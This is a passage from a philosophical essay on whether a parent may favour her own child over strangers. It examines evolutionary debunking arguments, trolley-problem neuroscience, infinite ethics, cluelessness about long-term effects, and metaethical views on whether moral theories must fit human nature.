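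Partialists are in a weaker position than egoists here, because they do favour their relatives, as evolution would lead us to expect. But the way they favour them doesn't match Haldane's arithmetic. Suppose the mother's choice between 10 units for her child and 8 for each of two strangers were about reproductive success instead of well-being. In genetic terms, helping her child would be worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to her. Helping the strangers would be worth nothing, however many there were, unless they could return the favour. Helping her child would also be worth nothing if he were adopted and unrelated to her. Yet partialists think that strangers matter, and that parents owe an adopted child as much as a biological one.

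Hooker (2016), in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, also attacks the attempt to debunk egoism and parts of ordinary morality. One of his examples is the belief that we should give a large benefit to an old, infertile relative rather than a small one to a young, fertile relative. Singer and de Lazari-Radek agree that evolution doesn't readily explain this belief, but say it follows from universal benevolence, which always requires us to give the larger benefit. If we also believe that the old relative should come before a stranger who would gain still more, they suspect another bias, because we learn morality from our parents and elders, who gain when we believe that family comes first.

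That may be so, but such explanations are easy to find. A large religion or empire gains when its members believe they should care for people outside their families, and its teachers may have spread that belief for that reason. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, observes that philosophers' opinions about which moral views have an evolutionary explanation tend to match the views they already hold suspiciously well.

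### Whether the belief that pain is bad survives

Kahane doesn't rest his main objection on any such doubts. He grants that evolution explains partiality and doesn't explain universal benevolence, and argues that utilitarians are still in trouble:

1. Universal benevolence tells us to count everyone's good equally, but it doesn't tell us what is good for anyone. Without an account of well-being, it gives no guidance.
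2. The belief that pain is bad is among the easiest of all moral beliefs to explain by evolution. A creature that enjoyed breaking its bones would leave few descendants.
3. If an evolutionary explanation is enough to discredit partiality, it is enough to discredit the belief that pain is bad.
4. If there is some way to save the belief that pain is bad, partialists can use it to save partiality.

If the utilitarian accepts the third step and gives up every belief that evolution explains, she keeps the principle of equal concern but has almost nothing she can count as good or bad for people. The views of well-being most likely to survive are those that could never have helped anyone reproduce, such as the view that the best life consists of ascetic contemplation or celibate communion with God. Sidgwick had feared that the "Cosmos of Duty" would turn out to be a chaos, and Kahane says that if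 the chaos is gone, it is only because nothing is left in the cosmos.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer had anticipated part of this problem. They replied that if evolution explains every theory of well-being, none has an advantage over the others in this respect, and we can choose between them on other grounds. Kahane compares this to followers of a cult who disagree about what makes their leader great. If they discover that they admire him only because of brainwashing, they shouldn't go back to arguing about which of his qualities is greatest.

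Kahane thinks it is hopeless for utilitarians to claim that evolution has nothing to do with the belief that pain is bad, and that their own argument against partiality rules this claim out. A tendency to favour one's own children would be useless to a parent who didn't also think that hunger, injury and death were bad for those children. So if natural selection explains the first attitude, it must have favoured the second too.

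A utilitarian might accept that evolution explains our belief that pain is bad, but say that, on reflection, we can also see by reason that it is bad. Many parents will say the same about their duties to their children. If she replies that their belief is only a product of evolution, they can make the same objection to her belief about pain.

Some realists take a bolder approach and assume from the start that pain is bad. Pain usually accompanies injury, so natural selection led creatures to avoid it and, eventually, to believe that it was bad. If it is bad, that belief is true, even though selection favoured it for its usefulness. Skarsaune (2011) argues similarly in *Darwin and moral realism* by considering both possibilities. As Kahane explains it, if pain is bad, evolution can have led us to the truth, and if it isn't, we would have been badly mistaken whatever evolution had done. Defenders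 of this approach answer the worry that it is cheating by pointing out that nobody can show that eyesight is reliable without relying on some beliefs about the world either. If the approach is legitimate, a partialist may assume that parents have special reasons to care for their children, and conclude that natural selection led parents to a true belief as well.

Finally, the utilitarian could join Street in giving up realism. If value depends on our attitudes, it is easy to explain why pain is bad, since nearly everyone hates it. But nearly everyone is also partial to family and friends, so universal benevolence would be hard to defend, though not inconsistent.

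### Two ways to save the badness of pain

In their 2014 book *The Point of View of the Universe*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer argued that pain already motivates us by the way it feels, so our ancestors would have gained nothing by also believing that it was bad. Jaquet (2018), in *Evolution and utilitarianism*, objects that if natural selection gave us a dislike of pain, and the belief that pain is bad grew out of that dislike, then the belief still comes from a process that doesn't track the truth.

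Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, questions whether natural selection gave us our hatred of pain. Perhaps our earliest ancestors already hated pain but didn't feel it when injured. Any that began to feel it, through a random mutation, would have avoided injury better and left more descendants. On this account, evolution made injury painful but didn't make us hate pain. To explain the original hatred, Bramble suggests that even simple creatures could notice that pain was bad for them.

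If Bramble is right, utilitarians have the contrast they need. Among animals, parental care is most common where the young need it to survive, as natural selection would predict, while sea turtles bury their eggs and leave. These facts don't fit very well with an explanation partialists might offer, that parents love their children because they notice that the children have a special claim on them.

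But Bramble's story is highly speculative. He admits that hatred of pain and the link between pain and injury might have evolved together, in which case Kahane's explanation would succeed. He thinks this unlikely because we could then have evolved to hate any feeling, whereas pain seems to deserve our hatred. But to a creature that had evolved to hate a feeling, that feeling would probably also seem to deserve it. Bramble replies that pain is unpleasant in a way that most things we merely want to avoid are not. That is true, but it is weak evidence for a theory about the first creatures that felt anything.

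Jaquet instead holds that what is right doesn't depend on our attitudes, but what is good for a particular person does. On this view, pain is bad for me because I dislike it. Evolution may have caused the dislike, but that doesn't cast doubt on my belief that pain is bad for me, because the dislike makes the belief true. Universal benevolence is a truth about what is right, and Jaquet defends it against the evolutionary objection in the way de Lazari-Radek and Singer proposed.

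Jaquet gives reasons for this beyond its convenience. He cites Railton's remark that it would be "intolerably alienated" to think something could be good for a person without appealing to him at all, even if he were rational and fully aware. Jaquet also uses the example of the murderer Charles Manson. To find out whether a life of killing was good for Manson, we would probably have to investigate what he wanted and enjoyed, but we can know that the killing was wrong without doing so.

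Jaquet's proposal is the more promising of the two, but it doesn't suit every utilitarian. It suits those who think that well-being consists in getting what one wants, or that pleasure is a feeling one likes for its own sake, but not those who think that pleasure is a single kind of feeling and would be good even for someone who didn't care about it. The proposal may also help some partialists. If what is good for a person can depend on what she cares about, perhaps some of her reasons for acting can too. This is close to Williams's idea that people's deepest projects justify them in doing less good than they could. Such reasons might explain why a devoted mother may put her child first, but not why an indifferent father has duties to his.

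### Brain scans and runaway trolleys

Another attempt to discredit our non-utilitarian judgments relies on psychology as well as evolution. Most people think it permissible to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, but wrong to push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley with his body. In 2001 the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they judged dilemmas like these. Thinking about "up close and personal" harms, such as pushing the man, produced more activity in regions associated with emotion. According to Greene's dual-process theory, quick emotional reactions produce most judgments that an act is wrong whatever its results, while slower, more controlled thinking produces most utilitarian judgments.

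In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008), Joshua Greene argued that the evolutionary origin of our moral reactions should make us trust utilitarian judgments more. Our ancestors could hurt one another only at close range, so we react strongly to harming someone by pushing them and hardly at all to harming them by pulling a lever. They also couldn't save anyone on another continent, which would explain why a child drowning in front of us moves us more than one dying far away. Greene thought that neither the method of harm nor the distance mattered morally.

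The philosopher Selim Berker replied in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that the argument depends entirely on the last claim. Psychologists can discover that people react to physical closeness, but a brain scan can't show that closeness doesn't matter morally. If we already know that it doesn't, we can reject judgments based on it without knowing which part of the brain produced them. Similarly, a scan might show that a mother's reaction depends on whether the child is hers, but she already knows this and thinks her reaction should depend on it.

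Crisp adds that emotion can't explain the disagreement among philosophers. He is willing to bet that if Frances Kamm or Judith Thomson, who both reject utilitarianism, stated their fundamental principles in a brain scanner, their brains would show the same kind of activity as Singer's or Greene's.

Later research has supported some of Greene's findings better than others. In the 2001 study, people who approved of close-up harms seemed to take longer to decide, as if they had to overcome an emotional reaction. In 2009 Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the data and traced this result to a few dilemmas in which almost everybody quickly rejected the harm. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys then asked people to answer immediately, under time pressure and while doing another task, and to answer again after thinking it over. Most of those who ended with a utilitarian answer had given it the first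 time, so their answer can't have depended on slow reasoning. But in a replication across 45 countries, published in 2022, people in every group of cultures were less willing to sacrifice someone when it meant using their own physical force.

So people's judgments depend on a factor that few would defend on reflection. This gives critics of utilitarianism a fair reason to rely less on the footbridge case. The finding has little bearing on partiality, because someone may be willing to push the man and still care no more about strangers than other people do.

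### What debunking adds

Singer and de Lazari-Radek call their evolutionary argument "persuasive but not decisive", and say that Parfit also gives it some weight. Crisp, once one of its main critics, has since moved towards their conclusion. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, which shares its title with their original paper, Crisp (2025) still holds that egoism resists debunking at least as well as universal benevolence does. But he now has doubts about self-interest for a different reason. He imagines visiting two planets. The inhabitants of one are prepared to waste well-being for no reason. Those of the other give no weight to whether a benefit goes to themselves. He finds the people on the first planet easier to call irrational.

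Many people would agree with him, but the example does little to settle the mother's case. A partialist can also think it irrational to waste well-being, and helping one's own child isn't a waste. The comparison also doesn't involve evolution. Crisp himself thinks that because equally capable philosophers disagree about these questions, they should suspend judgment and try to learn why.

Debunking therefore gives utilitarians a modest advantage over a mother who says only that her child obviously comes first, since we would expect that to seem obvious to her even if it were false. It helps them much less against a partialist who can explain why a shared life or a child's dependence on her calls for special care, because utilitarians would still have to show that her explanation is wrong. Evolution also gives the mother a reason to be careful, since she can expect her love for her son to feel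 like a good reason even when it isn't one. This could happen when he wants another toy and the same money would buy medicine for a child she will never meet.

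## Whether equal concern can guide action in a vast or infinite world

Suppose the mother buys the medicine instead of the toy. To show that she did right, a universal utilitarian must consider more than her son's disappointment and the other child's recovery. The theory counts every being at every time, so it also counts the people the recovered child will meet, the children he will have, and everyone they affect for as long as anyone lives. The total may be infinite, and even if it isn't, nobody can foresee most of what goes into it.

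### When the total is infinite

Nobody knows whether the universe is infinite, but Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, gives reasons to take the idea seriously. Measurements suggest that space has no overall curvature, which is consistent with an infinite universe but doesn't prove that it is infinite. A leading theory of the universe's early expansion also implies that there are infinitely many regions where life could arise. If every large enough region has some fixed chance, however small, of containing people, an infinite universe should contain infinitely many people.

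Such a universe would contain infinite happiness and infinite misery. Bostrom (2011) points out in *Infinite Ethics* that adding a finite amount to an infinite quantity leaves it unchanged, so nothing the mother does can change either total. By that measure, ending a famine is no better than causing one. Even a small chance that the universe is infinite creates the same problem, because it makes the expected amounts of happiness and misery infinite whatever anyone does.

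The natural repair is to add up how much better or worse off each person is in one outcome than in the other, instead of comparing totals. If the medicine gives one child 10,000 units, her son loses 1, and nobody else is affected, the outcome is better by 9,999 however many other people exist. This relies on the principle economists call Pareto, that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Few people would question that principle in a finite world, but in an infinite one it conflicts with the strictest form of equal concern.

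### Relabelling the people

Imagine one person for every whole number, including the negative numbers. In world A, everyone up to number 0 is happy. In world B, everyone up to number 1 is happy.

| | … | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **World A** | happy | happy | happy | unhappy | unhappy | unhappy |
| **World B** | happy | happy | happy | happy | unhappy | unhappy |

B is better for person 1 and the same for everyone else, so by Pareto it is better. But we can also turn A into B by giving each person the life of the person numbered one lower. Person 1 gets person 0's happy life, person 2 gets person 1's unhappy life, and so on in both directions. If it makes no difference who has which life, A and B are equally good. So we have to give up either Pareto or this strict form of impartiality.

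In *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, Hong and Russell (2024) mention a similar case from Joel David Hamkins and Barbara Montero, in which there is one person at each integer level of well-being. If everyone gains one unit, everyone is better off, but there is still exactly one person at each level.

A utilitarian can retreat to a weaker principle that covers only swaps between two people, the one that gave everyone equal weight in Harsanyi's theorem. No finite number of these swaps will turn A into B, so this conflict disappears, and her son's good still matters no more than a stranger's. If this were the only difficulty, she would lose very little by retreating.

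Askell shows that a further difficulty remains. We can see how it arises by dividing people into three infinite groups and comparing four worlds:

| World | Reds | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | happy | unhappy | unhappy |
| **2** | unhappy | happy | happy |
| **3** | unhappy | happy | unhappy |
| **4** | happy | unhappy | happy |

Suppose world 1 is at least as good as world 2. Moving from world 1 to world 2 makes infinitely many people unhappy and infinitely many others happy. Moving from world 3 to world 4 does the same to different people, since there are no more Greens and Blues together than Reds, as we can show by pairing them off one to one. If it doesn't matter who the people are, world 3 must be at least as good as world 4. But world 2 is better than world 3, because the Blues are better off and nobody is worse off, and world 4 is better than world 1 for the same reason.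 World 1 would then be better than itself. Assuming instead that world 2 is at least as good as world 1 leads to a similar contradiction, so neither world is at least as good as the other.

Askell concludes that most infinite worlds are incomparable in this way. This could apply even to the choice to give one child a dose of medicine. If people go on living for ever, the side effects of the dose may also continue for ever, helping infinitely many people and harming infinitely many others.

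### Better for everyone, but no better

Harsanyi hoped to derive utilitarianism from concern for each individual and the rules of rational choice. In *Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality* (*Noûs*, 2026), Nebel follows the same approach but concludes that if we are rational and want only what is best for each of infinitely many people, we must care about some of them more than others.

A case from *Problems for Impartiality* (Russell 2022) helps explain how concern for each person can conflict with giving everyone equal weight. A dangerous substance threatens two planets with equal populations. It will decay at some unknown time, and the later it decays, the more generations will suffer. We can leave it alone or bury it. Burying it will spare one planet, chosen at random, but will delay the harm and make it last longer.

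| Chance | If we leave it, who suffers | If we bury it, who suffers |
|---|---|---|
| **1/3** | generation 1 on both planets | generations 2–3 on one planet |
| **2/9** | generations 2–3 on both planets | generations 4–7 on one planet |
| **4/27** | generations 4–7 on both planets | generations 8–15 on one planet |

The table continues in this pattern forever. In every row, the same number of people suffer either way, such as two generations' worth in the first row. Someone who gives everyone equal weight can therefore be certain that burying the substance won't make things better.

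But burying it reduces the risk to every person. The first generation's chance of suffering falls from 1/3 to zero. For the second and third generations it falls from 2/9 to 1/6, because the harm reaches them only in the first row, on only one of the two planets. For the next four generations it falls from 4/27 to 1/9, and so on. Anyone who cares about each of these people should want to bury the substance. Hong and Russell show that such conflicts don't depend on adding up well-being. Prioritarians and people who are cautious about risk face them too.

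We can avoid the conflict by giving later generations less weight, because burying the substance is then better in every row. But to keep the sum finite when there are infinitely many people, the weights must shrink towards zero. Suppose the first person has a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. Everyone from the eleventh person onwards then has a combined weight of 1/1,024. A benefit of 0.01 to the first person would count for about five times as much as giving each of those people a whole unit.

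Nebel concludes that, on Harsanyi's individualistic approach, value must be fundamentally agent-relative. This view has appeal if some people must get more weight than others. If everyone had to favour the same people, those people would matter more than the rest, and it is hard to think of a reason why they should. Agent-relative value lets each of us favour different people, so nobody has to be less important from every point of view.

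This argument for partiality is surprising because it starts from the premises of a leading utilitarian. But it doesn't justify the mother's kind of partiality. If she gives her son a weight of 2 and every stranger a weight of 1, her total is still infinite. Weights of 1/(1 + *kN*), the curve that describes how people's generosity falls with social distance, also add up to infinity if the list of people never ends. To keep the total finite, the weights have to fall much faster, until nearly everyone who ever lives counts for almost nothing. The need for unequal weights also gives her no reason to put her son at the top of the list rather than a stranger.

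### Which principle to give up

Economists often use declining weights of this kind for future benefits. At a rate of 1% a year, a harm to 99 people today counts as much as the same harm to 100 people next year, and more than the same harm to two million people in a thousand years. Parfit asked his readers to imagine learning, just after their 21st birthday, that they would soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted more dessert. Russell agrees that discounting people's good may be outrageous, but thinks it is easier to defend than most philosophers suppose, given the problems with the alternatives.

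One alternative is to accept that many outcomes are incomparable. On an extreme version of this view, one outcome is better than another only if nobody loses by it. Hong and Russell point out that saving a drowning child would then be no improvement if the rescuer muddied his shoes. Askell's principles don't require anything so extreme, because they are compatible with weighing a finite number of gains against a finite number of losses. But they don't rank acts that each help infinitely many people at the expense of infinitely many others.

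Another option is to deny that giving everyone better prospects always makes an act better overall. We could then leave the substance alone, but it would be hard to explain to the people on the two planets how we had done so out of concern for them. Or we could bury it and deny that two acts must be equally good if their results are certain to be equally good. Hong and Russell think a theory that rejects this sort of principle has a devastating problem, because the point of comparing risky acts is to get better results.

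Russell argues that equal concern may also prevent us from ignoring the rest of the universe and doing what is best in our own part of it. Suppose two planets each have a dangerous substance, and each decides for itself whether to bury it. Burying it gives a planet an even chance of escaping all harm and lowers the chance of every bad outcome it might suffer. So each planet, considered alone, should bury its substance. But if both do so and exactly one escapes, the result is the right-hand column of the table, which by an equal count is no better than the left. What is best here may therefore depend on what is happening in places we can't affect.

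Incomparability seems the least damaging of these options for a utilitarian. She can still say that a stranger's pain matters as much as her son's, and that relieving it is an improvement when only finitely many people are affected. But she may often be unable to say which act is best. Russell isn't sure whether infinite ethics is a pointless distraction or the most important subject. He also notes that the impartiality he is testing concerns which outcomes are better, not what a parent should do with the only dose of a medicine.

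Equal concern also makes it hard to avoid a conclusion that Russell takes from Pascal, that any increase in the chance of an infinite good outweighs any finite benefit. A utopia lasting a trillion trillion years would then be worse than a gamble that almost certainly brings misery for the same period but has a one in a trillion trillion chance of a utopia that never ends. When the mother decides whether to pay for medicine, she would have to consider only which choice makes endless happiness more likely, and she has no idea which one does.

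### Effects nobody can foresee

Ignorance is also a problem in a finite world. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves describes someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. This delays both of them, and then the people they meet, by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds usually changes which sperm fertilizes the egg. A different child is born, does different things and has different descendants. Within a few generations, these effects will be far larger than the benefit to the old lady.

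The effects of an act need not fade like ripples on a pond, as G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart hoped, because the new people born as a result don't have smaller effects on the world than their parents did. Nor can we expect the good and bad effects to cancel out exactly. Suppose an act has 10,000 independent side effects, each equally likely to add 1 unit or take 1 away. The net effect will be about 80 units on average, in one direction or the other, and it tends to grow with the number of side effects. So we can hardly ever know which act will actually have the best results.

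Greaves thinks that this kind of ignorance, which she calls simple cluelessness, is harmless. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a dictator in the next century, but so might walking past her, and we have no reason to think one more likely than the other. If we give these possibilities equal probabilities, they cancel out in the expected value, leaving only the benefit we can foresee. This argument relies on the principle of indifference, which, as we saw with the factory's cubes, can't be right without restrictions. Greaves replies that some restricted version must be sound, because we rely on one whenever we give heads and tails equal probability, and that applying it here seems as safe as applying it anywhere.

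She thinks a different kind of ignorance is a serious problem. In cases of complex cluelessness, we have some reason to think that one act will have better long-term effects and some reason to think the other will, and we don't know how to weigh them. Her example is giving money for bed nets that protect children from malaria. Charity evaluators mainly count the young children whose lives the nets save. But saving children also changes the size of the population, both because they may grow up to have children and because parents may have fewer children when more survive. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments don't mirror each other as the two stories about the dictator do, so we can't assume they cancel out.

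*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) assigns numbers to a case like this. A donor can pay for bed nets, which would give a child 10 units, or grant a sick child's wish, which would give that child 1. Future people will have 50 units if natural resources last and −100 if the resources run out. If she grants the wish, the chance of running out is 30%. If she pays for the nets, population growth might make that chance anything from 30% to 80%, and the evidence doesn't support any particular figure in that range.

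The expected value of granting the wish is 6. The expected value of the nets is 15 if the chance is 30%, but −60 if it is 80%. The nets are better only if the chance is below 36%. If the donor picks a figure, an equally reasonable person might pick another and reach the opposite conclusion. If she refuses to pick one, a common rule permits any act unless an alternative is better on every reasonable figure, so she may choose either charity.

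That rule could make utilitarianism undemanding. Maria, who had to give away most of her income, could perhaps keep it if the long-term effects of her gifts were uncertain enough. But the same reasoning could permit her to steal from the charity, which is a good reason not to use it to answer the objection that the theory demands too much.

### Effects nobody has thought of

The donor at least knows that resources might run out. An engineer who promoted coal in 1750 couldn't have weighed the risk of global warming, because nobody had thought of it. Our acts presumably also have important effects that nobody has thought of. Philosophers call this unawareness, and sometimes represent it by adding a "catchall" possibility that stands for everything nobody has considered.

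It is hard to set a probability for the catchall. The principle of indifference can't help, because we would have to list the possibilities before we could divide the probability equally among them. Kollin and colleagues quote other researchers who found "no particularly principled way" to set it. We would also have to say how good or bad the unknown effects would be. Suppose the catchall has a probability of only 1%, but if it is true, the nets could be up to 10,000 units better or worse than the wish. The catchall could then add anything from −100 to 100 to the expected difference between them, when the benefits we can foresee differ by 9.

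A utilitarian may reply that if we know nothing about these effects, they are as likely to be good as bad and should cancel out, like the effects of helping the old lady. This reply has some force, but we aren't completely ignorant. Some well-meant projects have backfired, others have done more good than anyone expected, and we can't tell how closely either group resembles the choice we face. This is therefore a case of complex cluelessness, and if we adopted a prior on which the effects cancel, we would be choosing it without support from the evidence.

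She could also argue that she loses nothing by assuming that unknown effects are small, because if they aren't, she has no idea what to do anyway. But the same argument would support any assumption that let her reach a decision, including that unknown effects are enormous and always favour bed nets. She needs a reason to think that small effects are more likely, and the many large, unexpected effects of past inventions count against that view.

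Some utilitarians hope to escape this problem by focusing on events that would settle the future for a very long time, such as human extinction. They think preventing one would be clearly good. Greaves and William MacAskill doubt that any plausible uncertainty undermines the case for this work. Kollin and colleagues think they are too confident, because efforts to prevent a catastrophe can make it more likely. Reducing nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence, for example, and research on dangerous germs might help someone make a weapon.

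### Setting effects aside

Kollin and colleagues' answer, which they call bracketing, is to set aside the effects we can't estimate. In the charity case, we know that the nets are better for the child at risk of malaria and that the wish is better for the sick child. We don't know which gift is better for future people, so we leave future people out of the comparison. The nets are then better by 10 to 1.

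One way to do this, bottom-up bracketing, is to consider each person separately and leave out anyone for whom we can't say which act is better. This can give strange results. Suppose the effects of two policies depend on whether a volcano erupts, and we have no idea how likely that is.

| Policy | If it erupts: Ann, Bob, Cal | If it doesn't: Ann, Bob, Cal | Total either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| **J** | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 10 | 11 |
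| **K** | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20, 0 | 20 |

J is better for Ann. For Bob, J is better if the volcano erupts and K is better if it doesn't, so we can't say which policy is better for him. The same is true of Cal, with the two possibilities reversed. If we leave both men out, only Ann remains and we choose J, although K is certain to produce 20 units and J only 11.

Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer top-down bracketing, in which we look for the largest groups for which we can compare the two acts' total effects. Here that group is all three people, so we choose K. *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, a 2026 essay, defends the person-by-person version instead, pointing out that the policy with the higher total isn't better for everyone, since one person loses by it. This resembles the complaint that utilitarians overlook the separateness of persons, and is likely to persuade the same people. But Bob and Cal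 might reasonably object that one of them is certain to lose 20 units because nobody knew which of them it would be.

In either version, we may have to choose B over A, C over B, and A over C. Kollin and colleagues reply that bracketing can guide choice without ranking outcomes from better to worse. They also propose a rule for a series of choices, which prevents a person from trading her way to something worse than she started with. This makes bracketing more workable but moves it further from utilitarianism, which tells us to choose the act with the best expected results.

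Bracketing is still impartial in one sense, because we leave people out only when we can't tell what would be better for them, and we would treat anyone else in the same position the same way. But in practice it favours people who live near us in time. It is also partly agent-relative, like Jackson's argument for helping those we know best, because each person brackets from her own position, and the mother will leave out different people than another child's parents will. It still doesn't give her son any priority when she can estimate the effects on everyone involved.

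The result can also depend on how we divide up the people affected. Our acts change who will be born, so we often can't ask what would be better for a particular future person. Kollin and colleagues suggest we could consider regions of space and time instead. But we might be unable to compare the effects within a large region, but able to compare those within some smaller parts of it. We would need a reason to draw the boundaries in one place rather than another, and equal concern for people doesn't provide one.

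### Whether partial theories escape

Greaves observes that any plausible moral theory gives some weight to the goodness of consequences, so these problems also affect theories other than utilitarianism. Nearly all partialists think we should help strangers when it takes little sacrifice. If they count everyone's well-being, they face the same infinite totals and unknown effects, and giving extra weight to one's own child won't outweigh an unknown effect on billions of people.

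Bostrom considers theories that combine a concern for total well-being with special obligations. In an infinite world, he thinks, the concern for total well-being can't guide action, and whether the special obligations still can depends on the theory. If a mother's duty to feed her son comes from their relationship, she can know that she has it without estimating the state of the world in a thousand years. She can likewise know that she has a duty not to frame an innocent man. But if strangers' needs can override these duties when the stakes are high enough, she has to know how high the stakes are, and distant effects might always make them high.

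She could answer that strangers have a claim on her only when she can foresee how her act would affect them. She would then have to rescue a drowning child she doesn't know, but she wouldn't have to consider that child's unknown descendants. This is a sensible limit on the duty to help, and it fits most people's idea of kindness better than maximizing the good of the universe does. But it is also a form of bracketing. If a partialist may set unknown effects aside, a utilitarian can ask to do the same, and they would still disagree about how much her son should count.

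The partialist does better if bracketing fails, because she still has her special duties when her concern for everyone doesn't settle what she should do. That makes her theory easier to live by, but it isn't evidence that the duties are real. We could also follow a rule to always obey the oldest person in the room, however little we knew about the future.

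## Whether a moral theory can be correct if it does not fit human nature

People who disagree about whether a mother has a real duty to put her son first all assume that moral views can be correct or mistaken. They may also disagree about what makes a view correct, and the answer affects how much it matters that universal utilitarianism goes against ordinary feeling. Physicists don't count it against relativity that most people find it unnatural to think that time passes at different rates for different observers. But a diet that human beings couldn't digest would be bad for them, even if it seemed nutritious. Critics who call utilitarianism unnatural need to show that a moral theory is more like a diet than like a theory in physics.

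### Truths that hold whatever anyone thinks

Sidgwick and Parfit were realists, who held that moral claims can be true whatever anyone believes or wants. If they were right, the fact that equal concern feels unnatural does not by itself count against it. People once felt sure that heavy stones fall faster than light ones, and anyone can show that they were wrong by dropping two stones. Moral claims can't be tested that way, so realists need some other way of finding out which are true, especially as evolution gives us reason to distrust much of what seems morally obvious.

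In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, Sinhababu proposes that we can learn what is good through introspection, or attending to what an experience is like. Introspection tells us that sounds have volume, and Sinhababu thinks it can also tell us that pleasure is good. He compares this to Galileo using a telescope that worked well on earth to look at Jupiter. He thinks our other ways of forming moral beliefs must be unreliable, because they have led societies to opposite conclusions even about genocide. He concludes that pleasure is probably the only good thing.

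Introspection shows that pleasure feels good to the person who has it. It is much less clear that introspection shows everyone has a reason to produce more pleasure, because that isn't a fact about how an experience feels. Sinhababu also accepts that we can't learn by introspection which acts are right. So even if his argument succeeds, the utilitarian still has to show that the mother ought to produce as much pleasure as she can.

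Moral realism doesn't favour utilitarianism over other theories. Ross was a realist too, and he thought people have several basic duties besides doing good. A mother can likewise hold that parents owe their own children more than they owe other children, and that this would be true even if no parent felt it.

### Truths that depend on what we value

Street rejects realism and defends constructivism, on which a person's reasons depend on her own values. Roughly, the mother has a reason to do something if that follows from her values, once she has corrected any factual mistakes and inconsistencies. Suppose she learns all about poverty abroad, reflects that every other child matters to somebody, and still puts her son first. On this view she then has good reason to put him first, partly because of her attachment to him, and there is no further truth that she has missed.

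This view of ethics suits the critics best, but it doesn't fully support their position. A kidney donor who cares about strangers almost as much as about his family would have different reasons from the mother's, and a person whose deepest value was everyone's equal good would have reason to live as a utilitarian. Universal utilitarianism could then be correct for some people and not for others, which isn't really what either side means by "correct". Philosophers also imagine a perfectly consistent Caligula who values torturing people above everything else. Street accepts that he would have reason to torture people, though she thinks that real human beings are very unlike him.

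Other constructivists try to avoid this result. Korsgaard, following Kant, argues that anyone who values anything must also value humanity, in other people as well as in herself. If she is right, the mother must care about strangers, however she reflects on her values. But valuing each person's humanity isn't the same as maximizing total well-being, and Kant thought it ruled out some ways of raising that total.

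### Attitudes that we can adopt

In his half of the book he wrote with Williams, Smart defended utilitarianism without claiming to know that it was true. He assumed that moral judgments chiefly express attitudes, a view called non-cognitivism, so he tried to make utilitarianism attractive rather than prove it. He appealed to generalized benevolence, the wish for all people, or perhaps all sentient beings, to be happy. He thought this wish was present in any group worth discussing ethics with. He expected some people to remain unpersuaded, but he didn't count that as an objection.

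People can still reason about attitudes. Smart pointed out that "Boo to snakes" is consistent with "Boo to reptiles" but not with "Hurrah for reptiles". Similarly, someone who approves only of acts that do the most good can't consistently approve of the mother helping her son instead of the two strangers. But that person can restore consistency by changing either attitude.

Smart's main argument against his rivals was that they seem heartless. If a man keeps a promise when breaking it would prevent misery, he appears to care more about a rule than about people. Smart noted that Ross could resist this appeal by insisting that his principles are true whether we like them or not, but someone who thinks principles express attitudes can't. The argument is persuasive about promises, which Smart considered too much a matter of social convention to be an ultimate principle. It is much less persuasive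 about the mother, since nobody would accuse her of worshipping a rule. If ethics depends on attitudes people already have, then love of family matters too, since it is at least as common as generalized benevolence and usually stronger.

On Smart's view, then, the unnaturalness of equal concern is a practical difficulty. A utilitarian invites people to adopt an attitude that competes with attitudes they already value. Many will decline, and neither side can say the other has overlooked a fact.

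### Whether reasons must connect with motives

Some critics argue more directly from human nature. In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) defends Bernard Williams's view that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from motives she already has. Williams counted loyalties, projects and patterns of emotion as motives, and he thought deliberation could involve imagination as well as working out means to ends. So a man who has never thought about prisoners may have a reason to help them if he would come to care about them after picturing their lives clearly.

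A partialist can turn this into an argument against utilitarianism:

1. The mother has a reason to pass over her son only if sound deliberation could lead her to do it from her present motives.
2. She loves him so much that it couldn't.
3. So she has no reason to pass over him.
4. Morality can't require her to do what she has no reason to do.

The claim about where deliberation would lead her is much harder to defend than it looks. She already cares somewhat about strangers, and if she imagined their children as vividly as her own, her concern might grow. It might not grow enough to change her choice, but we can't know that without knowing her. Someone like a kidney donor could well decide, after the same deliberation, to help the strangers.

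The argument also fails for some parents who don't love their children. Julian Savulescu, one of Williams's critics, objected that on this view parents who didn't care about their children would have no reason to care. Grau replies that such parents could often come to care through deliberation, in which case they do have a reason. His reply doesn't cover parents who couldn't. Williams was willing to call such people cruel or selfish without saying they had a reason to change. But a partialist who thinks every parent owes their child special care needs a reason that applies to these parents too.

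Savulescu holds that the badness of pain gives us a reason to relieve it, whatever our motives. Grau points out that if we can have reasons that don't depend on our motives, we could equally have one to care about human beings as such. We could also have one to care about our own children. So a partialist doesn't have to accept Williams's theory of reasons, and may be better off without it.

### Whether we can be obliged to do what we can't bring ourselves to do

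James Griffin claimed that moral norms must fit the limited wills of "agents like us". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that our natural partiality, which may be genetic, makes us unable to do some acts. He relied on the principle that "ought implies can", which means that nobody has a duty to do what they can't.

Much depends on what "can't" means. The mother can't cure her son by wishing, but she can send his school fees to a clinic abroad, because she knows how to make a bank transfer and nobody would stop her. If being unwilling excused her, it would also excuse a miser who couldn't bear to part with a coin. Griffin uses "can't" in a stronger sense, to mean that no normal person could do it. This may be true of leaving one's own child to drown to save two others, but not of giving away a large part of one's income, because some people do that and live happily.

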